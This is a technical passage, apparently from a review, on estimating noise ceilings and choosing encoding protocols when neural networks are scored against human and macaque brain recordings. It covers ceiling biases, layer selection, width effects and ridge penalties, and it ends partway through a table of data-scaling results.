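Leave-one-out correlation is the simplest estimator. The researcher correlates one person's responses with the average responses of everyone else, repeats this for each person, and averages the results. The average of the others stands in for the unknown signal, but it still contains some of their noise. If all $N$ people have the same signal and equally noisy recordings, the estimate is therefore too low:

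$$\mathrm{Corr}\left(y^{(j)}, \bar y^{(-j)}\right) = NC \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{(N-1)\,\sigma_s^2}}}$$

Here $y^{(j)}$ is the response of person $j$ and $\bar y^{(-j)}$ is the average response of the others. For the example voxel, the estimate is 0.35 with four people and 0.46 with sixteen.

Trial-to-mean correlation compares one person's pass through the story (a "trial") with an average that includes that same person. The person's noise is on both sides of the comparison and correlates with itself, so the estimate is too high, at 0.66 with four people and 0.54 with sixteen. With only one person it would be exactly 1, whatever the quality of the recording. As more people are added, both estimates approach 0.50, this one from above and the other from below, so they can look like upper and lower bounds.

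### Predicting one person from the others' voxels

Both correlations compare a voxel with the voxel in the same place in other brains. Leave-one-out prediction instead treats the other people's recordings like a network's activations. The researcher fits a linear mapping from all of their voxels to one voxel of the target person, so the method does not depend on voxels matching by location. The ceiling estimate is the correlation between the mapping's predictions and that voxel's responses on held-out data.

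Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues introduced this method in their 2021 comparison of language models, and added an extrapolation because a prediction from a few noisy brains will fall short. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, describe the procedure in three steps. They predicted each target person from subsets of the other participants, extrapolated the results to infinitely many participants, and combined the ceilings of the individual voxels into one value. The extrapolation fits the curve

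$$c(n) = v\left(1-e^{-n/\tau}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of people used for the prediction and $c(n)$ is the correlation they achieve. The fitted number $\tau$ sets how quickly the curve flattens, and $v$ is the level it flattens to, which becomes the ceiling. For the dataset in which people read short passages, the result was 0.32. Only five participants had completed both of its experiments, so no more than four people could predict the fifth, and the rest of the curve was extrapolation.

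The choice of curve matters a lot with so few people. Suppose everyone has the same signal, the true ceiling is 0.50, and the prediction is the average of the $n$ other people. The correlation is then 0.316 with two other people and 0.378 with four. The exponential curve through those two points levels off at $v = 0.393$, its estimate for infinitely many people, but five would already reach 0.395. The exponential flattens too early, while the real correlation keeps rising slowly towards 0.50.

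Some researchers use a simpler version that predicts each person's brain data from one other person at a time. *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (Aw and Toneva, 2022) used recordings of eight people who each read a chapter once, which gave 56 pairs of a target person and a source person. Aw and Toneva scored predictions with a matching test in which guessing gives 0.50. The average ceiling was 0.61, and the models they had trained to summarise books reached 0.60, which they reported as 98% of the ceiling. After subtracting the chance score from both, the models reached 0.10 out of 0.11, or about 91%. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) also predicts each participant from one other, for a book chapter and for spoken stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*.

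A single brain is a noisy predictor, so the correlation between two people for the example voxel is only 0.25, half the true ceiling, even if their signals are identical. Regression can raise this correlation by combining many voxels of the source brain, since their noise partly averages out.

Millet and colleagues instead estimated the ceiling by replacing their speech network's activations with the average brain activity of all the other listeners. They computed it on 290 people and published their scores both with and without dividing by it. With that many people, noise in the average is a minor problem. But averaging also removes whatever differs between listeners, no matter how many are included.

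### When people's signals differ

All the calculations so far assume that everyone has the same signal. Maier and colleagues call this the homogeneous regime and treat it as an idealisation that repeated showings to one person can approach. Data from different people generally belong to the heterogeneous regime, where the signal differs between people.

They describe the reproducible part of each response as a mixture of underlying signals that the stimulus evokes:

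$$s_t^{(j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(j)}\,\phi_{k,t}$$

Each $\phi_k$ is one underlying signal over time, $K$ is the number of signals, and $w_k^{(j)}$ is the weight of signal $k$ in this voxel of person $j$. When people listen to a story, one signal might follow the loudness of the voice and another how surprising the words are. The signals are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The weights are the same for everyone in the homogeneous regime and differ between people in the heterogeneous regime. The difference might be anatomical, because a voxel at the same coordinates in two brains covers tissue with different functions.

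Averaging across people averages their weights as well. With very many people, Maier and colleagues show, both leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlation approach

$$NC \times \cos\left(w^{(j)}, \bar w\right), \qquad \cos\left(w^{(j)}, \bar w\right) = \frac{\sum_k w_k^{(j)}\bar w_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k \left(w_k^{(j)}\right)^2\;\sum_k \bar w_k^2}}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of everyone's weights. The cosine is the correlation between this person's noise-free signal and the group's average noise-free signal. It equals 1 if the two have the same shape and is smaller otherwise, so the estimate stays below the true ceiling however many people take part.

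Suppose the example voxel follows the loudness signal with a weight of 0.8 in everyone. It follows the surprise signal with a weight of 0.6 in half the people and −0.6 in the other half. Each person's signal variance is $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, as before, so everyone's true ceiling is still 0.50. In the group average, the surprise signal cancels and only loudness remains. The correlation between any one person's signal and that average is 0.8, and the estimates approach $0.50 \times 0.8 = 0.40$:

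| People | Leave-one-out, same weights | Trial-to-mean, same weights | Leave-one-out, different weights | Trial-to-mean, different weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Infinitely many | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With different weights, trial-to-mean correlation is no longer an upper bound. In this example, it falls below the true ceiling once there are more than eight people. The two estimates still converge, so a researcher with a hundred subjects would see them agree at about 0.40 and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that this is the true ceiling.

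An encoding model can score above 0.40 because its mapping is fitted to each person separately. If a network has features for loudness and surprise, the mapping can give surprise a positive weight for one listener and a negative weight for another.

Leave-one-out prediction has the same flexibility, so in principle it can reach the true ceiling. Maier and colleagues explain this geometrically. If a film has 1,000 time points, a voxel's response is a list of 1,000 numbers, which is a direction in a space with 1,000 dimensions. All the weighted sums of the other people's voxels form a flat region in that space, like a tabletop in a room. The regression finds the point in this region closest to the target's response, which is like the shadow of a stick on the table. With far more time points than predicting voxels, the estimate is

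$$NC \times \cos \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the target's true signal and the flat region. If some weighted sum of the other voxels reproduces the signal exactly, the angle is zero and the estimate is correct. An angle of 37 degrees gives a cosine of 0.8, and with it the same shortfall as in the table. The angle can be above zero because the other recordings are noisy, or because the target person's signal contains something that the other recordings lack.

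Adding people can shrink the angle, but it also adds thousands of predictors, and a regression with too many predictors fits noise and predicts held-out data poorly. The first effect raises the estimate and the second lowers it, so there is no reason to expect the estimate to follow a simple exponential curve as the number of people grows.

### Tests on real and simulated recordings

Maier and colleagues checked these results on three datasets, each paired with simulations in which they knew the true ceiling. Two of the datasets each contain one person's responses to pictures shown repeatedly. THINGS fMRI1 has 1,049 voxels in the early visual area V1, and THINGS EEG2 has 17 electrode channels. The third dataset, Sherlock, has fMRI recordings of 16 people who each watched the same 48-minute television episode once. From it, they used 296 voxels in V1 and 327 in IT, each with 1,976 time points.

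They simulated a 10-by-10 grid of voxels. Each underlying signal had a centre on the grid and weaker weights in voxels further away. They kept the centres fixed to mimic the repeated pictures. For each simulated person, they moved every centre at random by up to five voxels in each direction.

With fixed centres, leave-one-out correlation approached the true ceiling from below and trial-to-mean correlation approached it from above, as the formulas predict. With moving centres, both settled below the true ceiling, and trial-to-mean correlation stopped being an upper bound at about eight people.

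Leave-one-out prediction gave higher values than leave-one-out correlation in both regions of the real Sherlock data. In the matching simulations, though, it levelled off far below the true ceiling, and an exponential extrapolation would not have reached that ceiling either. This is partly because the V1 voxels of 15 other people already make 4,440 predictors, more than twice the number of time points.

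The simulations can't show how far off the estimates are for the real Sherlock viewers, because many combinations of settings reproduce the observed curves equally well but have different true ceilings. The advantage of leave-one-out prediction over leave-one-out correlation doesn't prove that people's weights differ either, since regression also gains by averaging out noise across neighbouring voxels. Maier and colleagues ran their own tests on pictures and a television episode, but the studies they list as using leave-one-out prediction are all about language. The mathematics applies to any stimulus, but the size of the bias for stories is unknown.

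### Scores above 100%

Suppose a language model has a raw brain score of 0.42 on the example voxel. The true ceiling is 0.50, so the model reaches 84% of it. A researcher who estimates the ceiling from a very large group of people gets 0.40 and reports 105%. With sixteen people and leave-one-out correlation, the estimated ceiling is 0.34 and the reported score is about 125%.

A model can exceed a correct ceiling only by chance, so a score clearly above 100% shows that the ceiling is too low. The same error is harder to spot in a weaker model because its score stays below 100%. For example, if the ceiling is set at 0.40 when it should be 0.50, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 75% instead of 60%.

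Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why encoding models so often exceed ceilings from leave-one-out prediction. They cite *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023), which compared language models before and after instruction-tuning (extra training on examples of instructions and good responses). Instruction-tuning raised brain scores by 6.2% on average, but some of the larger models gained little or nothing. Aw and colleagues suggest that these models may already have been close to the noise ceiling. If the ceiling was too low, these models still had room to improve, and there must be another reason why they didn't.

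The same doubt applies to the 2021 result in which GPT2-xl reached nearly 100% of the estimated ceiling on two of three datasets. If the true ceiling for a dataset were 0.40 instead of 0.32, a reported 100% would become 80%. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) also divided their scores by 0.32, but acknowledged that how to compute a noise ceiling "remains an open issue in the field".

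The choice of ceiling can make a large difference to a model's normalised score. In a recent study, Oota and colleagues tested networks on brain recordings of four people watching the film *Life*, and estimated each person's ceiling by predicting their recordings from those of the other three. When they gave the multimodal model Qwen-2.5-Omni 24-second clips instead of 3-second ones, its normalised score rose from 0.67 to 0.943, close to the estimated ceiling. But if the estimated ceilings were 80% of the true ones, the corrected score would be 0.75. The relative gain from longer clips, about 41%, would stay the same, because both scores would shrink by the same factor.

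Each participant had seen *Life* twice. d'Ascoli and colleagues based their within-person ceiling partly on those repeated viewings, and their network's normalised score averaged 0.54. The two results are not directly comparable, since the networks differ and Oota and colleagues left out voxels with a ceiling below 0.05. Still, a reader who saw only the normalised scores could easily conclude that one group's network had nearly reached the ceiling and the other's was about halfway there.

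The bias can also distort comparisons between brain areas. Suppose a model reaches 60% of the true ceiling in two areas. In the first, people respond similarly and the cosine is 0.95, so the model appears to reach 63%. In the second, people differ more and the cosine is 0.60, so it appears to reach 100%. The model then seems to explain the second area better only because people differ more there. Dividing each voxel by its own ceiling before averaging also gives the second area too much weight.

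*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* relies on a comparison of this kind. The researchers tested whether language models better predict brain areas that respond consistently to the same concept in different formats. After dividing by the ceilings between participants, they found correlations of 0.46, 0.02 and 0.63 across areas for the three types of stimulus. They concluded that their findings held because all three correlations were still positive, though 0.02 is practically zero.

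### Reporting an interval

When people's signals differ, the recordings give only a lower bound on the ceiling. Maier and colleagues recommend making that bound as high as the data allow. For each voxel, the researcher computes leave-one-out correlation, leave-one-out prediction, and versions of that prediction with fewer predictors, then keeps the highest result. One version predicts a voxel only from the same voxel in the other people, and another uses only the average of the others. The researcher has to choose the method on separate validation data, because choosing the highest of several noisy estimates on the test data would favour whichever was high by luck.

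The test data also need to be separate from the training data. Brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other, so randomly chosen test moments partly duplicate the training moments next to them. Maier and colleagues advise testing on continuous blocks, leaving gaps between those blocks and the training data, and filtering the two sets separately, because some filters spread information across time.

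The researcher then reports the same kind of interval as for repeated showings that differ. It runs from the raw score to the raw score divided by the lower-bound ceiling, capped at 1. A model with a raw score of 0.20 and a lower-bound ceiling of 0.25 gets an interval from 0.20 to 0.80, whereas the usual report would give only 0.80. For the model that appeared to reach 105%, the interval runs from 0.42 to 1, which contains the correct value of 0.84.

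An interval this wide says little about how much remains to be explained, but it does not make two models indistinguishable. A second model with a raw score of 0.18 on the same recordings has an interval from 0.18 to 0.72. The intervals overlap almost completely, yet the first model is ahead whatever the ceiling turns out to be, because the same ceiling applies to both. (Whether a lead of 0.02 is larger than chance is a separate matter.)

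### Ceilings for representational similarity analysis

Researchers who use RSA also estimate their ceilings from other people's brain data, with calculations that look almost the same. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defined the standard pair of bounds on the ceiling. A model's score is the average correlation between its dissimilarity matrix and each person's.

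For the upper bound, the researcher puts everyone's matrices on a common scale, averages them, and correlates the average with each person's matrix. No single matrix can have a higher average correlation with this group. The upper bound is higher than the true model would achieve, because the average includes some of these people's noise. For the lower bound, the researcher correlates each person's matrix with the average of the other people's matrices.

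For example, if every pair of people's matrices correlates at 0.30, the bounds are 0.41 and 0.69 with four people, and 0.50 and 0.60 with twelve. Both bounds approach 0.55 as the number of people grows.

These bounds are leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlation applied to matrices, but differences between people don't make the upper bound invalid. An ordinary RSA model uses the same matrix for everyone, so it cannot predict what is peculiar to each person and can at best match the centre of the group. An encoding model with a separate mapping for each person does not have this limit.

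*Statistical inference on representational geometries* counts variation between subjects as one reason even the true model scores below 1. A model close to the ceiling may still be wrong, but rejecting it would take more data. In *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones*, Kalm and Norris (2021) used the ceiling's lower bound as a threshold in their search for brain regions that represent sequences of images. They also checked that the bound was reliably above zero, since reaching a ceiling of nearly zero would mean very little.

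Many researchers display the RSA ceiling without dividing scores by it. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) compared models with people's brain responses to 165 natural sounds, and plotted the ceiling's lower bound next to the raw scores. Readers can see each model's raw score and its room for improvement, and an error in the ceiling doesn't alter any score.

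An RSA ceiling still has to match the data that the model is scored on. It did not in the 2014 study by Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, in which a reweighted network reached the noise ceiling for human IT. Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity*, explain that the original analysis averaged the human data across participants before scoring the models. Variability between participants was therefore the wrong basis for a ceiling. With a new method suited to fitted models, the best model no longer reached the ceiling's lower bound, though the shortfall was not statistically significant. They conclude that it appears overstated to say the model "fully explains" the human data.

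### One person's responses, or what people share?

Whether a ceiling is too low depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Maier and colleagues count everything that is reproducible in one person as signal. If a story would remind one listener of a childhood holiday every time they heard it, the resulting activity counts as signal. They note that a researcher testing whether a model captures what brains have in common should count only the underlying signals that most people share, which gives a lower true ceiling.

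Suppose a quarter of the example voxel's signal variance is personal and the rest comes from signals that most people have. The ceiling for everything reproducible is still 0.50, as before, and the ceiling for the shared part is $\sqrt{0.75/4} = 0.43$. A raw score of 0.40 is 80% of the reproducible ceiling and 92% of the shared ceiling. Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. A score slightly above 0.43 would not be an error, since the mapping might have picked up some of the personal part.

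Choosing the shared target does not remove the bias. People's brains can share the same underlying signals, such as loudness and surprise, but combine them differently in each voxel. The average of other brains is therefore too low a ceiling for a model with a separate mapping for each person. It would be the right ceiling only for a model that had to make the same prediction for everyone.

Published descriptions often blur this distinction. Kauf and colleagues describe their ceiling as an estimate for the best possible "average human" model, and Hosseini and colleagues use nearly the same words. Both groups apply their ceilings to encoding models with mappings fitted to individual participants, which can legitimately predict more than an average human would.

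Researchers could estimate both quantities by recording some of the material twice. Comparing a person's two viewings of *Life* shows how much of their response is reproducible, and the other viewers' recordings show how much of it can be predicted from other brains. The difference would be a rough upper limit on the part specific to that person, because it also includes whatever the regression between brains failed to recover.

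## What must be the same when each network is read out and fitted?

The encoding protocol is the set of choices a researcher makes when extracting features from each network and fitting them to brain data. Almost any of these choices can favour one network over another, and noise ceilings do not correct for this.

Gokce and colleagues evaluated their 600-odd vision networks with a single protocol. They used eight datasets: three sets of electrode recordings from macaques, two of human fMRI, two of EEG and one of MEG. To compare pretraining scales, they took the activations of one layer for each brain region and compressed them to 30,000 numbers per image. They then fitted a linear mapping for each subject by ridge regression and normalised its score on held-out images. Even a protocol this uniform involves choices that suit some networks better than others.

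### Choosing the layer

The best layer depends on the network and the brain region. Early layers of vision networks tend to predict early visual cortex best, and later layers predict IT best. In language models, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) found the best layer between 40% and 70% of the way through. Always using the last layer would understate how well each of these models predicts brain data, and by different amounts.

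Many researchers therefore try several layers and report the best one. If they choose it by its score on the test data, networks with more layers are more likely to get a high score by chance. Suppose every layer of a network has the same true score, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of 12 layers will then score about 0.016 above the true score, and the best of 48 about 0.022 above it. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar errors, but small biases matter when the top seven networks on the original Brain-Score leaderboard were within 0.009 of each other.

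Gokce and colleagues avoided this bias with nested cross-validation. They split the training images into five parts, fitted each layer's mapping on four and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been tested. Within each set of four parts, they chose the ridge penalty $\lambda$ by leaving out one image at a time and predicting the brain response to it from the other images. They then averaged each layer's normalised scores over subjects and kept the layer with the highest average, without using the final test images.

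For each region, all subjects in a dataset share the same chosen layer. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) instead uses the best cross-validated layer for each subject and region. Choosing separately for each subject helps a network whose best layer differs between people, but each choice is based on less data.

A layer chosen on one dataset may also be wrong for another. Gokce and colleagues ranked each network's layers by how well they predicted the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which has fMRI from eight people, and compared that ranking with rankings on other recordings. The rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 when the other recordings were also fMRI. With macaque recordings, the correlation was 0.83 for high-level visual areas but only 0.54 for early ones. A researcher who chose layers on human fMRI and then scored macaque V1 would often miss the best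 layer, which would lower some networks' scores more than others.

### Pooling over positions and word pieces

A layer of a vision network usually computes the same features at many positions in the image. An early layer of ResNet-152, for example, computes 256 features at each of 56 × 56 positions, or about 800,000 numbers per image. The researcher can keep all of these numbers, which is called flattening, or average each feature over all positions, which leaves 256. Averaging discards information about where things are in the image. Without that information, a V1 neuron's response is hard to predict, because the neuron responds to only a small patch of the visual field.

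Gokce and colleagues compared several mappings on six datasets. A linear mapping from flattened features had an average normalised score of 0.516. Two mappings from position-averaged features scored lower, with 0.428 for a linear one with a restricted number of dimensions and 0.440 for a small nonlinear network. Losing the positions probably explains much of the drop. Although these two mappings also had far fewer fitted parameters than the flattened one, a mapping that used attention to learn how much weight to give each position scored 0.503 with about as few parameters as the small network.

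No mapping was best on every dataset. A version of the attention mapping that shared most of its weights across subjects scored higher than the linear mapping on macaque electrode recordings (0.846 versus 0.801) but lower on MEG (0.414 versus 0.453).

Language models raise a similar problem because they divide text into tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) averaged the activations over each word's tokens to predict reading times, which come one per word. Cheng and colleagues used only the last token, because it alone can draw on the whole sequence. An average includes activations from before the model has received the complete word, so it could put a model that splits many words at a disadvantage.

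### Context and the delay of the blood response

A language model's activations for a word depend on how much of the preceding text the researcher supplies. Cheng and colleagues gave their language models at least 256 tokens of context for every word. Lin and colleagues fed in each whole text, and when it was too long for the model's context window, they began the next window with the second half of the previous one. On long texts, this rule gives more context to models with longer windows. GPT-2's window is 1,024 tokens and many newer models have much longer ones, so a newer model could score higher just because it received more context.

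The amount of context each network receives may matter a lot. In Oota and colleagues' study of film viewers, longer clips raised one network's score by about 41%. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* that context size helps explain why the order of processing in language models comes to resemble the brain's.

Researchers also differ in how they handle the delay of the blood response in fMRI. Cheng and colleagues entered the features at delays of one, two, three and four scans. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) uses a single delay of two scans for the whole cortex. Lin and colleagues smoothed the features of their story data with a standard curve for the blood response.

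Using a single delay can favour networks whose features change slowly. If the delay is wrong by one scan, slowly changing features, such as the topic of a story, will still be roughly right, but features that change with every word will not. Using four delays reduces this problem but quadruples the number of weights, so a layer with 5,000 features needs 20,000 weights per voxel.

### Why wide layers have an advantage

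Larger networks usually have wider layers, so they give the regression more features to combine. Suppose a voxel responds to word length, and each feature of an untrained network correlates with word length at only 0.1. If the features don't correlate with each other, the best weighted sum of $k$ features correlates with word length at $0.1\sqrt{k}$. That is 0.4 for 16 features and 0.8 for 64, which is high enough to predict the voxel well.

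Testing on held-out data penalises useless features, because each extra weight adds some estimation error. But it does not remove a wide layer's advantage, because the layer does predict new responses better. A wider network may therefore score higher because it has more features, rather than because of anything it learned.

Larger language models have often scored higher. Aw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between brain score and the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, concluded that larger models and more brain data would together yield very effective models of language processing in the brain. Neither result alone shows how much of the improvement comes from width and how much from better language modelling.

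Lin and colleagues tried to separate them. They used three reading-time datasets and two fMRI datasets, and began with 25 trained models whose final layers had between 768 and 9,216 features. Larger models predicted significantly better on three of the five datasets, with no significant trend on the other two.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes, with layers of 512 to 5,120 features. At four depths, they compared each trained model with an untrained version that had random weights. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained networks also predicted better at every depth. On the fifth, in which people listened to stories in a scanner, larger untrained networks predicted better at only one depth.

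The trained models usually still scored higher than the untrained ones, but their lead shrank as the models got larger. The decline was significant in 14 of 20 tests (five datasets at four depths), and the other six showed a decline that was not significant. On three datasets, including both fMRI ones, the lead fell to about zero at a few billion parameters. Lin and colleagues attribute the untrained networks' success to their width and to reservoir computing, in which a large random network mixes current and earlier inputs and a regression picks out the useful combinations.

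Larger trained models mostly still had higher raw scores, although the paper's title says that vectors from larger models predict "more poorly" once width is controlled. The difference between trained and untrained models is what shrank with size. For example, if training raised a small model's score from 0.05 to 0.15 and a large one's from 0.18 to 0.22, it would add less to the large model, but the large trained model would still predict best.

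Subtracting an untrained network's score from a trained one's also does not show how much of the prediction depends on training. Trained and untrained features can predict the same part of a response for different reasons. An untrained network might use many rough proxies for word length, while a trained one might use features for meaning that happen to correlate with word length. A regression using both sets of features would show how much of the response only the trained features can predict. Without that regression, the results show that trends in raw scores with model size are poor evidence of better language modelling, but they don't rule out that larger models have learned something more that helps predict the brain.

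Lin and colleagues also checked whether the lead shrank only because the larger models were approaching the noise ceiling. They had ceilings for two datasets, and nearly all scores on those datasets were below the ceiling. One of the ceilings was the 0.32 that may be too low. If it is, the models had even more room to improve.

### Width and effective dimensionality

A layer can have thousands of features that mostly repeat each other. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, therefore used effective dimensionality, which measures how many independent directions the activations vary along:

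$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal component. It is unrelated to the ridge penalty $\lambda$, which has no subscript. Principal components are uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Four directions with equal variance give a dimensionality of 4. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give 1.22, because 90% of the variance is along one of them.

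One study tested 568 layers, mostly from ResNets, on recordings from macaque IT and on human fMRI. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted both better. This held even when the study compared the same layer across differently trained networks. That layer had the same number of features in every network, so width cannot explain the result. The relationship also appeared with RSA, which fits no weights.

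The finding rules out the simplest version of the concern, that only the number of features matters. But it supports a related concern, that a high score could come from a rich set of features of which the brain uses only some. Elmoznino and Bonner point out that a network with many strong directions needs only partial overlap with the brain to predict it well. By their theory, such networks should generally do better even if the brain's representation has few dimensions.

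A preprint by Conwell and colleagues found no such relationship among trained vision networks of many kinds. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture affects effective dimensionality in ways unrelated to learning, so researchers should compare it only between similar architectures. The two groups also measured effective dimensionality differently. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged over image positions before measuring it, and their effect was weaker when they did not. This disagreement makes effective dimensionality a doubtful correction for a leaderboard that mixes architectures.

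Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern within language models, whose layers all have the same width. They measured each layer's dimensionality with a method that also allows for curved structure in the activations. In five of six language models, the rank correlation between dimensionality and fMRI score across layers was 0.82 or higher. They interpret high dimensionality as a sign that a layer represents more of the text's meaning, rather than as the cause of good predictions.

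Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, separate the two influences mathematically. For ridge regression on $p$ training stimuli, the expected prediction error is

$$E_g(p) = C \sum_i W_i \left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + p\lambda_i}\right)^2$$

$W_i$ is the share of the brain response that lies along the network's $i$-th direction, and $\lambda_i$ describes how much the activations vary along it. $\kappa$ is an effective penalty that depends on the ridge penalty and all the $\lambda_i$. The factor $C$ is the same for every direction. The regression learns a direction quickly if $p\lambda_i$ is large compared with $\kappa$. A network therefore does well if the brain response lies mainly along directions in which the network's activations vary strongly. Having many such directions is only one way to achieve this.

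The formula closely matched the measured errors across 516 layers from 32 vision networks. Trained networks predicted IT responses better than untrained ones because the responses lay along more favourable directions of the networks' activity, not just because the variance along each direction differed.

### Ways to equalise the features

A researcher can give every network the same number of features by keeping, say, the 100 principal components along which each layer's activations vary most, but those directions may not be the ones that predict the brain. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used reduced-rank regression, which finds the directions that best predict the recordings. They matched the full layer's score with only 1–3% of the original dimensions, an average of 20 for one podcast dataset, whereas they generally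 needed hundreds of principal components. Keeping only 100 components could therefore discard much of one network's brain-predictive information and little of another's.

The number of components can also change the conclusions about the brain. In *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026), features from descriptions of film scenes predicted more of the cortex with 128 dimensions than with 64. With 128, they also did relatively well in a network of frontal and parietal areas involved in cognitive control. In *SCRIBE* (2026), by contrast, a set of 65 features for meaning predicted the whole brain about equally well when cut to 33, so its score did not depend on having more features than a rival set of 35.

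Gokce and colleagues used a random projection, which replaces the original features with 30,000 random weighted sums of them. This avoids the bias of principal components towards the directions with the most variance. They compared projected and full features for four networks and found almost identical scores. For one of these, a vision transformer called DeiT-S, they also varied the size of the projection. Scores rose quickly at first and levelled off at about 30,000 to 50,000 dimensions, so a much smaller projection would have lowered this network's score.

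The projection reduces computation, but it does not give every network equal freedom to fit the data. After projection to 30,000 columns, a layer with 2,000 features still has at most 2,000 independent directions, while a layer with 800,000 features can have 30,000.

Another approach is to limit how many network units the regression may use. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that trained vision networks are easier to tell from random ones when the limit is very low. A low limit makes the test stricter, because a network scores well only if a few of its units already respond much like the neurons. It also lowers the score of a network that spreads the same information over many units, so the test doesn't measure quite the same thing as an ordinary brain score.

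Comparing networks of the same width rules out width as the cause of a difference in score. Aw and colleagues report a score of 0.220 for the language model LLaMA-13B and 0.229 for Vicuna-13B, which is the same network after instruction-tuning and so has the same width. Vicuna-13B also scored slightly higher than LLaMA-33B, which is more than twice as large and scored 0.227.

### When the same penalty is not a fair penalty

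Using the same ridge penalty for every network seems fair, but it can give identical information different scores. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features that contribute equally to a voxel's response. The first varies a lot, with squared values that add up to 1,000 over the training stimuli, and the second varies little, with a sum of 10. Ridge regression multiplies the ideal weight of each feature by

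$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

where $s$ is the sum of squares. With $\lambda = 10$, the first feature keeps 99% of its weight and the second keeps 50%. Without noise, the predictions correlate with the response at 0.95.

A second network has the same two features, but all its activations are ten times smaller. The sums of squares are 10 and 0.1, so the features keep 50% and 1% of their weights. The second feature almost disappears from the prediction, and the correlation falls to 0.72. The second network contains the same information as the first, and would also have scored 0.95 with a penalty of 0.1 instead of 10.

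Putting every feature on the same scale before fitting removes this difference, but not the effect of width. If a layer contains ten identical copies of a feature, the regression can spread the weight evenly over all ten, which makes the total squared weight, and therefore the penalty, ten times smaller. A fixed $\lambda$ can thus favour a wide layer just because it contains duplicate features.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain that the best penalty, $\lambda$, depends on the number of features, how they correlate and how well they predict. It is therefore usually fairer to use the same procedure to choose $\lambda$ for every network than to use the same value. The range of candidate values also has to suit every network. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* tries ten values between 100 and 1,000,000 and uses one for all 1,000 brain areas. This search would miss a network's best value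 if it were 10. Using one value for all areas is also a problem, because the value that is best on average may be wrong for many of them. When a model combines several sets of features, such as network activations and sentence length, Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend banded ridge regression, which chooses a separate penalty for each set.

The choice of penalty also matters for the width result. Lin and colleagues used ordinary regression for their main analysis and repeated it with ridge penalties of 0.1 and 1. One experiment in their sentence-reading dataset had about 308 training sentences per person and up to 5,120 features, all on the same scale. The sum of squares along an average usable direction is then about 5,000, so a penalty of 1 reduces the weight on that direction by only about 0.02%. The check therefore barely tests what a well-chosen penalty would have done on this dataset.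 This is less of a concern for the other four datasets, which had tens or hundreds of thousands of data points for fitting.

Using the same settings for every network can favor some networks over others. Reading every network at 50% of its depth favors those whose best layer is in the middle, and keeping a fixed number of principal components favors those whose brain-like directions have high variance. It is fairer to choose the best setting for each network, provided that the researcher searches equally hard for each one and uses only training data.

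These choices do not always change the ranking. Canatar and colleagues set the penalty to practically zero and still got a ranking similar to the one from Brain-Score's partial least squares. A researcher can check whether the choices change a ranking by repeating it with a few reasonable protocols.

### The amount of brain data used for fitting

Gokce and colleagues fitted the mapping on subsets of the training images to see how the score grew. They used the full features here, without the random projection. On all six datasets tested, each multiplication of the number of images by the same factor added roughly the same amount to the score, at least over the range they had. This is what "log-linear" means. They described the results with the curve

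$$S(F) = E - A F^{-\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the number of images for fitting, $E$ is the level at which the score would flatten, and $A$ and $\alpha$ set how far below that level it starts and how fast it approaches. The scores below are normalised and come from the linear mapping:

| Dataset | Training images per subject | Score with all of them | Fitted final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVSD, macaque electrodes | 22,248 | 0.801 | Above 0.9 |
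| NSD, fMRI | About 9,000 | 0.693 | About 0.8 |
| THINGS-fMRI | 8,640 | 0.458 | 1.0 |
| THINGS-MEG | 22,248 | 0.453 | 1.0 |
| THINGS-EEG2 | 16,540 | 0.447 | 1.0 |
| THINGS-EEG1 | 22,248 | 0.245 | 1.0 |

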